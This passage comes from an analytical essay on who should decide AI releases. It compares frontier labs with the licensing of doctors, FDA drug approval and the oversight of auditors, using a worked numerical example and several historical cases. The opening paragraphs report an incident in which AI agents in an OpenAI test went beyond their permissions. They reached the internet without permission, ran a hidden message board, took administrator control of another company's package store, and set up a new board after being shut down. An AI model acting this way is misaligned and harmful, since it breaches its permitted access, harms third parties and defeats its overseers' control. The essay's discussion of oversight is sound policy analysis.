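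OpenAI's behaviour before the attack is less reassuring. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the message board and getting on to the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test, and the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. By July 4 the agents had generated so much traffic that the package store crashed. OpenAI took the store offline the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company closed the holes it knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. The agents had a new message board by the following evening.

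*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but says the leaders who dealt with the crash didn't know about the message board, although another team had seen it in May. That could all be honest error, since large organisations often fail to pass on what some of their members know, and each signal must have looked less alarming at the time than it does now.

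It's harder to say the same about the warnings that the Times reported on September 29. Months before the attack, two employees had emailed top executives to say OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to Business Standard's reprint, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no new safeguards followed.

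OpenAI disputes the impression this leaves. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times report, quotes a spokesman as saying that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but needs to improve faster. Other complaints have followed. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say staff were raising security concerns before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that three former employees believe they were fired for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

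The dismissals are too disputed to be strong evidence. The emails are better evidence because the Times saw them, but we have only the word of two unnamed employees that nothing changed. We also don't know whether closer monitoring would have caught the agents. The exchange still matters for the whole argument, because two people with the kind of inside knowledge that premise 2 describes told their superiors about a risk, and the superiors decided otherwise. The executives may have known things that the employees did not. But OpenAI doesn't seem to follow the principle that whoever knows most about a risk should decide, so it would be odd for the company to ask the public to accept it.

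The terms of the outside investigation also bear on premise 4. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own inquiry were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that any removal of information important to their conclusions is noted in the report. They also admit that their wish not to deter companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their wording, though they stand by their findings. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody should call such a report independent. OpenAI had trade secrets to protect, and it volunteered more than it had to. But whether the safeguards worked is surely among the first things the public would want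 to know.

In the September essay, Amodei rejects the explanation that OpenAI is just a careless company and premise 4 holds for the others. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If competition pushes companies to lower their standards, as he believes, the good intentions of people in the labs may not be enough, even if they are real.

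Governments have interests of their own too. An official who wants his country to win the AI race may be no more cautious than an executive who wants to meet a release date. On the day the Times report came out, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on a one-page AI safety accord that Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "police yourselves".

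### Experts and bosses

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, according to the philosopher David Estlund. His reply to the expert who wants to rule is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon who is certain that you need an operation, for example, still needs your consent. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what governments ought to do. But he argues that authority over other people needs a justification they could accept from any reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise.

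A lab could answer that it doesn't claim authority over anyone. It only wants to sell a product, which companies normally do without permission, while the regulator gives orders and so has to justify them. This is a good answer for products whose risks fall mainly on the people who choose to buy them. It doesn't help much in the case of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's test, because a company that exposes strangers to a serious risk is making a decision for them, even if it never gives them an order.

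One reply comes from defenders of epistocracy, Estlund's word for rule by those who know. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), agrees that knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, but argues that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling. A defendant has a right to jurors who can follow the evidence and don't ignore it. Brennan thinks citizens likewise have a right to have high-stakes political decisions made competently and in good faith. On this view, a regulator who can't understand a frontier model would have no right to rule on its release, however many people had voted for the government that appointed them.

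Brennan's argument is a serious objection to accepting an ignorant regulator, but it gives the labs only limited support. Courts also turn away jurors who have a stake in the verdict, however well they understand the case, and a lab has a very large stake in the release of its own model. Even if the regulator is unfit, that doesn't entitle the lab to replace it, since the public may just need a better regulator.

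Estlund does allow for emergencies. He argues that after a plane crash, a flight attendant who takes charge of helping the injured can have authority over passengers who never agreed to obey. Staff who find their company's AI agents attacking another company might have similar authority to order colleagues to shut systems down, though presumably only for as long as the emergency lasts.

### A worked example

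A simple example with made-up numbers shows how people who know more about a risk can still lack the incentive to decide well. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 and may cause a harm of 100. The probability of harm is 2% for half of all models and 30% for the other half, so the expected harm is 2 for a safer model and 30 for a riskier one. Releasing a safer model is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8 to society, and releasing a riskier one is worth 10 − 30 = −20.

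The developer always knows which kind of model it has. It keeps the whole benefit but bears only 20% of the harm, perhaps because most victims can't sue. Its net benefit from a riskier model is 10 − (0.2 × 30) = 4, so it releases that model as well as the safer one. If it bore 50% of the harm, its net benefit would be 10 − (0.5 × 30) = −5, and it would hold the riskier model back. The regulator bears none of the harm and tries to do what is best for society, but its test identifies a model correctly only 80% of the time.

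| Who decides | What comes out | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Developer bearing 20% of the harm | Every model | (0.5 × 8) + (0.5 × −20) = −6 |
| Nobody, because all releases are blocked | Nothing | 0 |
| Regulator whose test is right 80% of the time | 80% of safer models and 20% of riskier ones | (0.5 × 0.8 × 8) + (0.5 × 0.2 × −20) = +1.2 |
| Developer bearing 50% of the harm | Safer models only | 0.5 × 8 = +4 |

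The developer bearing 20% of the harm has perfect knowledge but does worse than a rule that blocks everything. The regulator does better than both, even though it is often wrong. If the regulator's test is right with probability *q*, the expected value is 4*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 14*q* − 10. This is above zero when *q* is more than 10/14, so the test must be right more than about 71% of the time to beat a complete ban.

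The last row favors the labs. Once the developer bears more than a third of the harm, it holds back the riskier models on its own, and its better knowledge makes it a better judge than the regulator. If a regulator with the same 80% test insisted on checking the developer's decisions, it would wrongly block a fifth of the safer models and reduce the value from 4 to 3.2. Anyone who thinks liability law could give labs the right incentives therefore has a reason to leave more decisions to them.

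That depends on several things the example leaves out. No company could pay for half of a very large catastrophe, so the threat of having to pay would deter much less where it matters most. The developer might also keep only part of the benefit, and if it kept less than 60%, it would hold back the riskier model even while bearing only 20% of the harm. It may not know which kind of model it has, as OpenAI's experience in July suggests. The regulator might make one kind of mistake more often than the other, come under the industry's influence, or improve its test by getting information from the developer. Adding up expected values also treats a small chance of ruin like a steady run of small losses, which many people would reject. Finally, somebody has to decide that the benefit is 10 and the harm 100, which is partly one of Weinberg's trans-scientific questions.

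### An infallible lab and a blind regulator

Imagine a lab that is always right. By the public's own standards, every model it releases does more good than harm, and every model it holds back would have done more harm than good. But its directors choose their own successors, and no court or voter can overrule them. If only results matter, the public has no complaint. If freedom means not living at someone else's mercy, as the political philosopher Philip Pettit argues, the public is still unfree, much as a slave with a kind master is. The more basic problem in practice is that nobody outside the lab could tell whether it was infallible or had merely been lucky so far. If people could tell, most of them would probably take its advice every time, and then it wouldn't need the power to decide.

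A regulator could be perfectly accountable and still have no access to any lab and no way to test a model. It would hold public hearings, explain its decisions, and lose its powers if voters disliked them, but its approvals would be guesses. In the worked example, a test that is right half the time gives 14 × 0.5 − 10 = −3, so this regulator would do better to ban everything, and the public would lose all the safer models. Brennan's complaint about incompetent juries would apply to it in full. But its position would be easier to improve than the infallible lab's. It could refuse every application until the labs showed it their transcripts and let its staff run tests, whereas nobody would have the power to hold the infallible lab accountable.

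## Exclusive licensing: how doctors gained control of medicine and lost part of it

American doctors have come closer than almost anyone to turning what they know into a right to decide. They did it through exclusive licensing, which makes it an offence for anyone else to do the work and usually lets members of the occupation decide who may join and who must leave. This is the most a claim of competence can win, and it is what Abbott meant by full jurisdiction. Doctors needed most of a century to get it, and since the 1960s regulators, courts and governments have taken parts of it back.

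### Rival healers and the first licences

For much of the nineteenth century, "regular" doctors in the United States competed with homeopaths, who gave tiny doses of substances that cause symptoms like the patient's own, and with eclectics, who relied mainly on plant remedies. Patients had little reason to prefer the regulars. Wailoo, Jost and Schlesinger (2004), in *Professional Sovereignty in a Changing Health Care System*, write that healers of the early period were held in low regard and that their treatments did more harm than good. Homeopathic doses had no effect, so they were safer than the bleeding and mercury that regulars used.

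Regular doctors founded the American Medical Association (AMA) in 1847. Its first code of ethics barred members from consulting with healers who followed an "exclusive dogma", which was boundary work of the kind Gieryn described. But the association couldn't stop anyone from practising, because only the states had that power.

West Virginia passed one of the first strict medical licensing laws. Practitioners needed a certificate from the state board of health, which they could get by holding a degree from a "reputable" medical college, by having practised in the state for the ten years before March 1881, or by passing an examination. The board rejected the degree of Frank Dent, an eclectic physician who had practised for about six years. He kept treating patients, and the state prosecuted and fined him. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Dent v. West Virginia* in January 1889. Justice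 Stephen Field reasoned that anybody may need a doctor but few people can judge a doctor's learning and skill, so patients have to rely on the licence.

Field's argument from information asymmetry is a good one for having licences, but it doesn't settle who should grant them. West Virginia's board consisted of doctors, and other states copied the law. The University of Oregon article *Tell Me Mohr*, about the historian James Mohr, credits these laws with turning an unregulated occupation into a profession with government backing, but adds that the outcome wasn't predetermined.

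### The Flexner Report

The United States had 162 medical schools in 1906, 85 in 1920 and 69 in 1944, according to figures that the blog Healthcare Economist (2006) takes from a paper by the economist Reuben Kessel. The population grew from 85.5 million to 138.4 million over the same period, so the number of schools per 10 million people fell from about 19 to 5. Before this decline, stricter licensing had not made doctors scarce because new schools opened as fast as the states raised their requirements, according to the blog's summary of the sociologist Paul Starr's work.

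Many of those schools were businesses. Flexner (1910), in *Medical Education in the United States and Canada*, counted 155 schools and found that more than 120 depended entirely on students' fees. Lecturers often divided the income among themselves. One professor in Louisville had agreed to pay $3,000 for his post, largely because former students would call him in to see their patients. A large school in the east spent more on publicity ($4,700) than on its laboratories ($3,500). Licensing examinations did little to expose such schools, because the exams were mostly written and candidates could cram for them. Flexner proposed that the United States keep 31 schools, all of them university departments.

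According to *The Revisions of the First Autobiography of AT Still*, a history of osteopathy, the AMA had already inspected 160 medical schools and approved only 82. Because doctors had commissioned and carried out that survey, it looked self-interested, so the AMA asked the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching to repeat the work. The foundation sent Abraham Flexner, a former schoolmaster with no medical degree, who visited the schools and checked what he saw against the AMA's records. The most influential judgement of American medical education therefore came from an outsider with good access to insiders' information, which counts against the view that only practitioners can assess practitioners.

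Schools had begun closing before Flexner published his report, which had no legal force. The pressure came from state licensing boards. According to Starr, in a passage reproduced in National History Day's *Public Reaction*, the boards would stop recognising a commercial school's diplomas if it ignored the new standards, but meeting them would leave it with fewer students and higher costs. More and more states also adopted the AMA's list of unacceptable schools, so a private association's judgement of a school could determine whether its graduates were allowed to work.

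### Better treatment or better organisation?

Starr's *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982) is the best-known account of how doctors rose to power, and it stresses organisation. Starr wrote that early in the twentieth century "the competitive market was failing no one more than the medical profession" (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *A system at war with itself*), and that the profession organised to change the market. He denied that scientific progress guaranteed doctors' control. Modern medicine needs expensive hospitals and equipment, and whoever paid for them might have gained the power to give doctors orders. Doctors prevented this partly by opposing organisations that paid them salaries, even when other doctors ran them.

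A review in The New York Review of Books admired Starr's book but complained that it understated how much science had helped doctors defeat their rivals, and that it treated licensing as a way to cut the number of doctors while ignoring its effect on quality. The complaint about science has some merit, since the University of Kansas's *Educational and Institutional Reform* lists germ theory, vaccination and antiseptic surgery among the advances that had raised public respect for scientific medicine by the early 1900s.

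There is now better evidence on quality than Starr or his reviewer had. Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, compared US counties between 1900 and 1930 by their exposure to closures, based on how far they were from the closed schools, how many graduates those schools had produced, and when they shut. Closures within 300 miles reduced the number of doctors per person by 4%. Infant mortality fell by 8% and other mortality by 4%. The economists cautiously suggest that people may have been better off with fewer badly trained doctors.

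If that is right, the reform did more than limit competition among doctors. The finding supports closing bad schools, but a state agency using Flexner's criteria could presumably have closed the same ones. Better treatment probably explains why Americans came to want their doctors licensed, but the AMA gained so much say over who qualified because of organisation and law. Doctors then used their position to influence questions where medical knowledge gave them no special authority, such as whether a clinic could pay its staff a salary.

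The closures also changed who could become a doctor. All but two of the historically Black medical schools shut after the report, according to *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates*. *Shut Down and Shut Out* (Moehling, Niemesh and Thomasson, 2019) notes that women made up more than a tenth of doctors in some cities in 1900, but that their share of the profession then fell. Historians often link this decline to the closures.

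### Who decides whether a drug works

Doctors' first large loss of authority was over drugs. A 1938 law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but left doctors to judge whether it worked. The AMA helped them by reviewing products and giving the good ones a seal of acceptance, until it dropped the seal in 1955. When Senator Estes Kefauver proposed requiring companies to prove to the FDA that their drugs worked, the AMA objected that only doctors who used a drug widely, over a long time, could determine its value.

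Academic pharmacologists, who study how drugs act, had good reason to doubt that. Many patients recover anyway, and many feel better after taking any pill, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years and believe it works. Louis Lasagna of Johns Hopkins University, who had studied patients' responses to dummy pills, was among those who pressed for controlled trials, in which researchers compare patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not.

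The sedative thalidomide then caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer trained in pharmacology, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking the company for better evidence of safety. The scandal helped Kefauver's bill through Congress in 1962. Although the scandal concerned safety, the law's main new requirement was that companies show their drugs worked, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts.

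The FDA applied the new standard to old drugs too, with help from panels that the National Academy of Sciences assembled. By 1984 it had dealt with about 3,400 products and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. The maker of Panalba, a popular combination of two antibiotics, argued that doctors' widespread use of it was evidence that it worked. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 1970, so the profession's collective experience, which the AMA had presented as the only real test of a drug, no longer counted as proof.

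The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains in *Reputation and Power* (2010) how the FDA became strong enough to do this. Its reviewers weighed efficacy in the 1950s, before any law clearly required it, because nobody can say whether a drug's side effects are acceptable without knowing what good it does. They shared training and ideas with academic pharmacologists, and together the two groups worked out what a convincing trial looked like. The FDA acquired a reputation for competence among scientists, politicians and journalists, and for toughness among companies. Much of its expertise therefore came before its formal authority. On this account, governments should not wait for a law before hiring specialists.

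An agency's concern for its reputation can also distort its judgement. People are more likely to notice when the FDA approves a harmful drug than when it delays a useful one, and AIDS activists later forced it to confront the second kind of mistake. Doctors also lost less control than the AMA had feared, because once the FDA has approved a drug for one illness, they may generally prescribe it for others.

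### Competition law reaches the professions

The next challenge came from Lewis and Ruth Goldfarb, who were buying a home in Virginia and needed a lawyer to check the title. The local bar association had published minimum fees. The Goldfarbs wrote to 36 lawyers, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less than the minimum. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to exempt the "learned professions" from antitrust laws.

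Later that year, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against the AMA over ethical rules that kept doctors from advertising and from accepting some kinds of salaried or cut-price work. In 1979, the commission ordered the AMA to drop these restrictions. The Supreme Court divided equally in 1982, which left a modified version of the order in place. The AMA could still act against deceptive advertising.

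*Wilk v. AMA* was a harder case, because the AMA could say it was protecting patients from bad science. Chester Wilk and other chiropractors, who treat patients mainly by manipulating the spine, sued over a rule that discouraged doctors from working with them. The AMA had also run a Committee on Quackery to contain and eventually eliminate chiropractic. In 1987 the trial judge, Susan Getzendanner, found that the AMA's boycott of chiropractors was illegal, and an appeals court agreed in 1990. Getzendanner accepted that the AMA was sincerely concerned about scientific method. But she found it had not shown that its concern was reasonable throughout the boycott, or that it couldn't have protected patients in a way that restricted competition less, such as by educating the public. She declined to rule on whether chiropractic worked.

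State licensing boards seemed safer from antitrust law because they exercised the state's own authority. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners* (2015) describes a board of six dentists, one dental hygienist and one consumer that had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Dentists had complained mostly about these competitors' low prices and seldom about injuries. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) held that a board controlled by people who compete in the market it regulates has no antitrust immunity unless the state actively supervises it.

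These judges asked whether competitors had agreed to exclude someone and whether the stated reason justified it. Outsiders can assess both questions without knowing more about medicine or dentistry than the professionals do. But as Wilk shows, a court that won't decide whether a treatment works may end up protecting a rival who sells a useless one.

### Britain after Harold Shipman

Britain's General Medical Council (GMC), which dates from 1858, is the only body that can strike a doctor off the UK register, according to the Gosport Independent Panel's *The General Medical Council and its processes*. In January 2000 a jury convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, of murdering 15 patients. A public inquiry led by the judge Dame Janet Smith concluded that he had killed at least 215. The GMC had known since 1976 that Shipman had forged prescriptions to feed his addiction to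 pethidine, an opioid painkiller, but had only sent him a warning letter.

Smith's fifth report, in December 2004, examined the regulator, which she said had "focused too much on being fair to doctors" (The Irish Times, *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog*). She attributed this partly to doctors electing members, who may be reluctant to discipline colleagues whose votes they need. The Independent reported that she wanted elected doctors to lose their majority on the council. They then held 19 of its 35 seats.

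The government went further and abolished the elections. Since 2009 every member has been appointed, and half have been lay people. In 2012 the GMC moved its disciplinary hearings to a separate tribunal service, after criticism that the same organisation investigated doctors and judged them. The service still belongs to the GMC but runs hearings independently.

Doctors still explain to a tribunal what a competent colleague would have done, but lay members help decide what should happen next. The reform divided decision authority without requiring lay members to have medical expertise. It also made the council depend more on the government's appointments process, which matters if the government has its own reasons to go easy on a hospital. It's hard to know how much safer patients became, because Shipman was so unusual that the absence of another murderer like him is little evidence that the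 reform worked.

### Does private inspection help patients?

American hospitals offer a rare chance to measure the effect of private oversight. To receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, a hospital can either pay a private organisation to accredit it or have a state agency inspect it. The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, has roots in the medical profession. The private option resembles the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed for AI.

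*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. The study followed about 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 or over who were admitted for 15 common medical conditions or six common operations, and adjusted for differences between the patients and between the hospitals.

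| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, operations | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, operations | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' overall rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the researchers' preset standard for statistical significance, and they pointed in opposite directions. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by another private organization.

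The study compared two kinds of inspection and included no uninspected hospitals, so it can't show that inspection is useless. Hospitals also chose their inspector, so the groups may have differed in ways that the adjustments missed. Other findings are mixed. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and five reported none. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), a favourable American comparison, came mostly from Joint Commission staff and measured whether hospitals followed recommended care. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* found no significant improvement and a possible rise in deaths. On this evidence, a private inspector's certificate shouldn't count for much until someone has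 checked it against results.

### How the frontier labs compare

Field's argument for licensing applies quite well to AI. Most people who use a model can't judge how carefully its maker tested it, just as most patients in 1889 couldn't judge a doctor. Like doctors, the labs have a financial interest in the standards they recommend. But doctors accepted checks in return for their privileges, or had checks imposed on them, and most of those checks have no equivalent at the labs.

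| Feature | Doctors | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable results | Researchers can count deaths and readmissions among many similar patients | Testers can count capabilities and everyday failures, but not rare catastrophes |
| Individual liability | A patient can usually sue the doctor who made the mistake | Claims normally fall on the company, and seldom on the person who approved a release |
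| Expulsion | A state board or the GMC can end a doctor's career | No professional body can bar an engineer or expel a lab |
| Common entry standard | A degree, examinations and a licence | None |

The lack of measurable results seems to be the most serious gap, because it makes the others harder to fill. Doctors also measured their results poorly for a long time, and their standards improved once researchers ran controlled trials and compared death rates. Labs could start in a similar way by measuring the harms that happen often enough to count, such as agents breaking into systems.

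The competition cases are a warning to labs that want to set limits together. The AMA lost *Wilk* despite its good intentions, and the dentists' case suggests that courts will closely examine rules that competitors write for their own market. That case concerned state boards, though, and Congress could exempt an agreement among AI companies from competition law. If it did, the same reasoning would favour having officials actively supervise the agreement.

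But a frontier lab is more like a drug company than a doctor in one important way. It makes a product, knows more about it than anyone else, and sells it to people it will never meet. Since 1962, American law has treated a drug company's greater knowledge as a reason to make it produce evidence, while leaving the decision on approval to the FDA. The FDA's reviewers can judge drugs they couldn't have invented because they know what a good trial looks like and can refuse approval until they see one. A single law could give AI regulators the power to refuse approval, but they don't yet have a test of catastrophic risk as trustworthy as a controlled trial.

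## Auditor independence: how accountants lost the right to police themselves

American law requires a public company to have its accounts checked by a private accounting firm, which the company chooses and pays. Accountants won this work in 1933 partly by claiming they could do it better than the government. They also policed themselves for decades, until Congress ended self-policing in 2002.

### A check that the client pays for

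In an audit, outside accountants examine a company's financial statements and give an opinion on whether the statements fairly present its finances. The company's managers write the statements, and the auditors test them, for example by counting the stock in a warehouse or asking customers to confirm what they owe. Investors who don't make these checks themselves rely on the auditors' opinion.

An auditor who refuses to approve flattering accounts may lose the client. Accountants therefore distinguish two kinds of independence. An auditor is independent in fact if the client's wishes don't affect the opinion, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect that they do. An honest auditor who owned shares in a client might be independent in fact but not in appearance, while one who owned no shares might still give in to a persuasive finance director.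 Outsiders can't observe an auditor's state of mind, so most of the rules concern things they can check, such as shareholdings, fees and family ties.

### "Our conscience"

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress wanted companies that sold shares to the public to disclose more about their finances. According to Fritz (2012), the curator of an online history of accounting standards, the first drafts of the Securities Act of 1933 called for an audit only if a company's accounts looked doubtful. Senators later considered having government employees audit every company that issued securities. Arthur Carter, who ran the accounting firm Haskins & Sells and led New York's society of certified public accountants, told them that a public accountant was "better equipped" to do the audits than the average government agency.

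Carter said that his members already checked the work of companies' own controllers. Senator Alben Barkley asked, "Who audits you?" Carter answered, "Our conscience." The American Accounting Association's *Arthur Hazelton Carter* counts this among the better quotations in the profession's history. The final law required audits by independent accountants and dropped the government auditors.

The senators probably hadn't tested Carter's competence claim properly. Wiesen (1978) reviewed the hearings in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, a study for a commission on auditors' responsibilities, and found that the committee knew little about auditing and didn't seem very interested. Witnesses had to tell it twice that 85% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits. The chairman hurried Carter along. Robert Healy, chief counsel of the agency that would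 first administer the law, could not tell the committee what auditors examined, "because I do not know what they do". Carter did have a good practical argument, that the country already had about 15,000 certified public accountants. A government audit service would presumably have had to hire many of them.

Carter was too confident about how much auditors knew. In 1938, McKesson & Robbins, a drug wholesaler, was found to have invented millions of dollars' worth of inventory and customers' debts without its auditors noticing. Wiesen recounts that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress had created in 1934 to regulate the securities markets, found that auditors were advised but not required to inspect inventory and write to debtors. The profession then made both practices standard.

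Accountants remained under some outside control. The 1933 act let investors sue them for negligence. The SEC could set accounting standards, but it lacked the staff to write them, so it left most of that work to private bodies. Accountants' own associations wrote the auditing standards and handled much of the discipline, although states issued the licences and the SEC could bar an auditor from practising before it. In the U.S. Senate's *Investment Trusts and Investment Companies* (1940), a witness for the profession assured senators that accountants had undertaken "to police our own profession".

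### Firms that reviewed each other

A series of corporate frauds and illegal payments in the 1970s brought Congress back to the question Barkley had asked. In 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the national professional body, set up a section for firms that audited public companies and required its members to undergo a peer review every three years. A June 1978 bill would have created an outside regulator, but it did not pass.

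The firm under review chose its reviewer, usually another audit firm. Reviewers read its manuals, interviewed staff and looked through files from some of its audits. They then gave an unmodified opinion (a pass), a modified one (a pass with serious reservations) or an adverse one. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) covers 1,982 of these reports from 1997 to 2007. Reviewers had passed 96.8% of the firms and given only ten adverse opinions.

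The firms' choice of reviewers suggests that this was not because nearly all the firms were good. Lennox and Pittman found 907 cases of a firm having two reviews in a row. After a modified or adverse opinion, 18 of 26 firms (69%) hired a different reviewer, compared with 32% after a pass. Reviewers could see that they might lose the job if they gave a harsh opinion, just as auditors could with their own clients. The profession also had a Public Oversight Board to watch over the process, but the AICPA paid for it and withdrew the money after a dispute over how much authority the board had.

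### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy-trading company, used partnerships run by its own finance chief to hide debts and report profits it had not made. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, mostly consulting. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees might one day reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

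Andersen had the expertise to see what was wrong with Enron's accounting, but it gave the decision to people whose success depended on keeping the client. Carl Bass, one of the specialists who advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions, objected to how Enron accounted for some of its partnerships. The partners in charge of the Enron audit disregarded some of his advice. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron's business.

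Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, cutting almost $600 million from its past profits, and went bankrupt on December 2. That month Deloitte & Touche, another big firm, gave Enron's auditor, Andersen, a clean peer review. In January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had almost ceased to exist.

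Deloitte's peer reviewers may have been sincere, since they could examine only a sample of Andersen's work, but they had not warned anyone about the firm behind the most notorious audit failure in decades. In June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen had also audited, admitted to a fraud of nearly $4 billion. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved

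The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC's supervision. The SEC appoints its five members, no more than two of whom may be certified public accountants, and approves its budget and rules. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies, so the audit firms can't cut off its funds as the AICPA did to the earlier board.

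| Function | Before 2002 | After 2002, for audits of public companies |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | States licensed accountants, and firms joined the AICPA's section | A firm must also register with the oversight board |
| Inspection | Another firm, chosen by the firm under review | The board's own staff, every year for firms with more than 100 such clients and at least every three years for the rest |
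| Auditing standards | An AICPA committee | The board, with the SEC's approval |
| Discipline | The AICPA, the states and the SEC | The board can also fine, suspend or bar firms and individuals |

Accountants still perform audits, and private bodies still write the accounting rules that companies follow. In Abbott's terms, accountants kept the task but lost much of their control over who may judge it. Companies also still pay their own auditors, although the act weakened this conflict of interest. A committee of the client's directors, rather than its managers, now hires the auditor, and an auditor may no longer sell the same client most kinds of consulting. Three former SEC chairmen had urged Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress only required the partners in charge to rotate.

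Some accountants thought the change sacrificed expertise. Peer reviewers had been practising partners who knew the latest methods, whereas the board's inspectors had to leave their firms. The accounting scholar Zoe-Vonna Palmrose called this "a very significant trade-off". The concern is fair but modest, because the first inspectors averaged 12 years' experience in public accounting. Inspecting an audit mostly means checking whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, and someone with that much experience should be able to tell.

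### Clients paid more attention to the old reviews

If independent inspection was an improvement on peer review, one would expect companies to take more notice of its results. Lennox and Pittman tested this by counting the clients each audit firm gained and lost in the year after a report. They compared the peer reviews with the board's first 545 public inspection reports, from 2005 to 2007.

| Report on the audit firm | Firms with a net gain of clients | Firms with a net loss of clients |
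|---|---|---|
| Peer review: pass, no weaknesses | 16.6% | 8.0% |
| Peer review: modified or adverse | 6.2% | 26.6% |
| Board inspection: no weaknesses | 21.4% | 10.9% |
| Board inspection: several weaknesses | 32.2% | 34.2% |

Firms lost clients after a bad peer review, but after a bad inspection about as many firms gained clients as lost them. Lennox and Pittman found no significant effect of inspection results on client gains and losses, even after allowing for firm size. Size could distort the comparison because big firms have more of their audits inspected, so their reports list more weaknesses, and they also gain and lose clients more often. In the simplest comparison, however, firms with clean inspections did somewhat better than firms with several weaknesses, and the gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Clients may have responded weakly rather than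 not at all.

Lennox and Pittman attribute the difference to what the board leaves out of its public reports. A peer review gave an overall grade and described any serious problems in the firm's quality controls, which are its systems for training staff, accepting clients and checking its own work. The board publishes a list of faulty audits but no grade. Under the act, it must also keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. When Lennox and Pittman separated the weaknesses in the peer reviews by type, they found that clients had responded mainly to those in quality controls.

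Peer reviews gave clients some information even though firms chose their own reviewers. A bad grade from a reviewer the firm picked is quite strong evidence against it, even if a good grade means little. The board's inspectors apparently agreed, because they began with the firms that had done worst in peer reviews. Of the firms they inspected in 2004 that had an earlier review, 12% had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3% of those inspected in 2005 and none in the next two years.

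These results count against the simple view that independent regulators replaced a sham, but they don't show that the old system produced better audits, because they measure what clients noticed. Other research on audit quality is divided. Lennox and Pittman cite a study of an insurer's private records in which audit firms with bad peer reviews tended to overwork their staff and accept risky clients. They also cite an early version of *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, by Gunny and Zhang, which linked breaches of accounting rules in the board's reports to less reliable company earnings but found no such link for peer reviews.

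### KPMG steals the exam

KPMG's conduct showed how much audit firms cared about the inspections. The firm had been doing badly in them, and in 2015 it hired a member of the board's staff, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. Over the next two years, another board employee, who hoped for a job at KPMG, leaked more lists. Senior KPMG partners had staff recheck the listed audits and improve the files before the inspectors came. KPMG reported the leak in 2017 after one of its partners raised the alarm, and in 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the leak and separate cheating on training exams.

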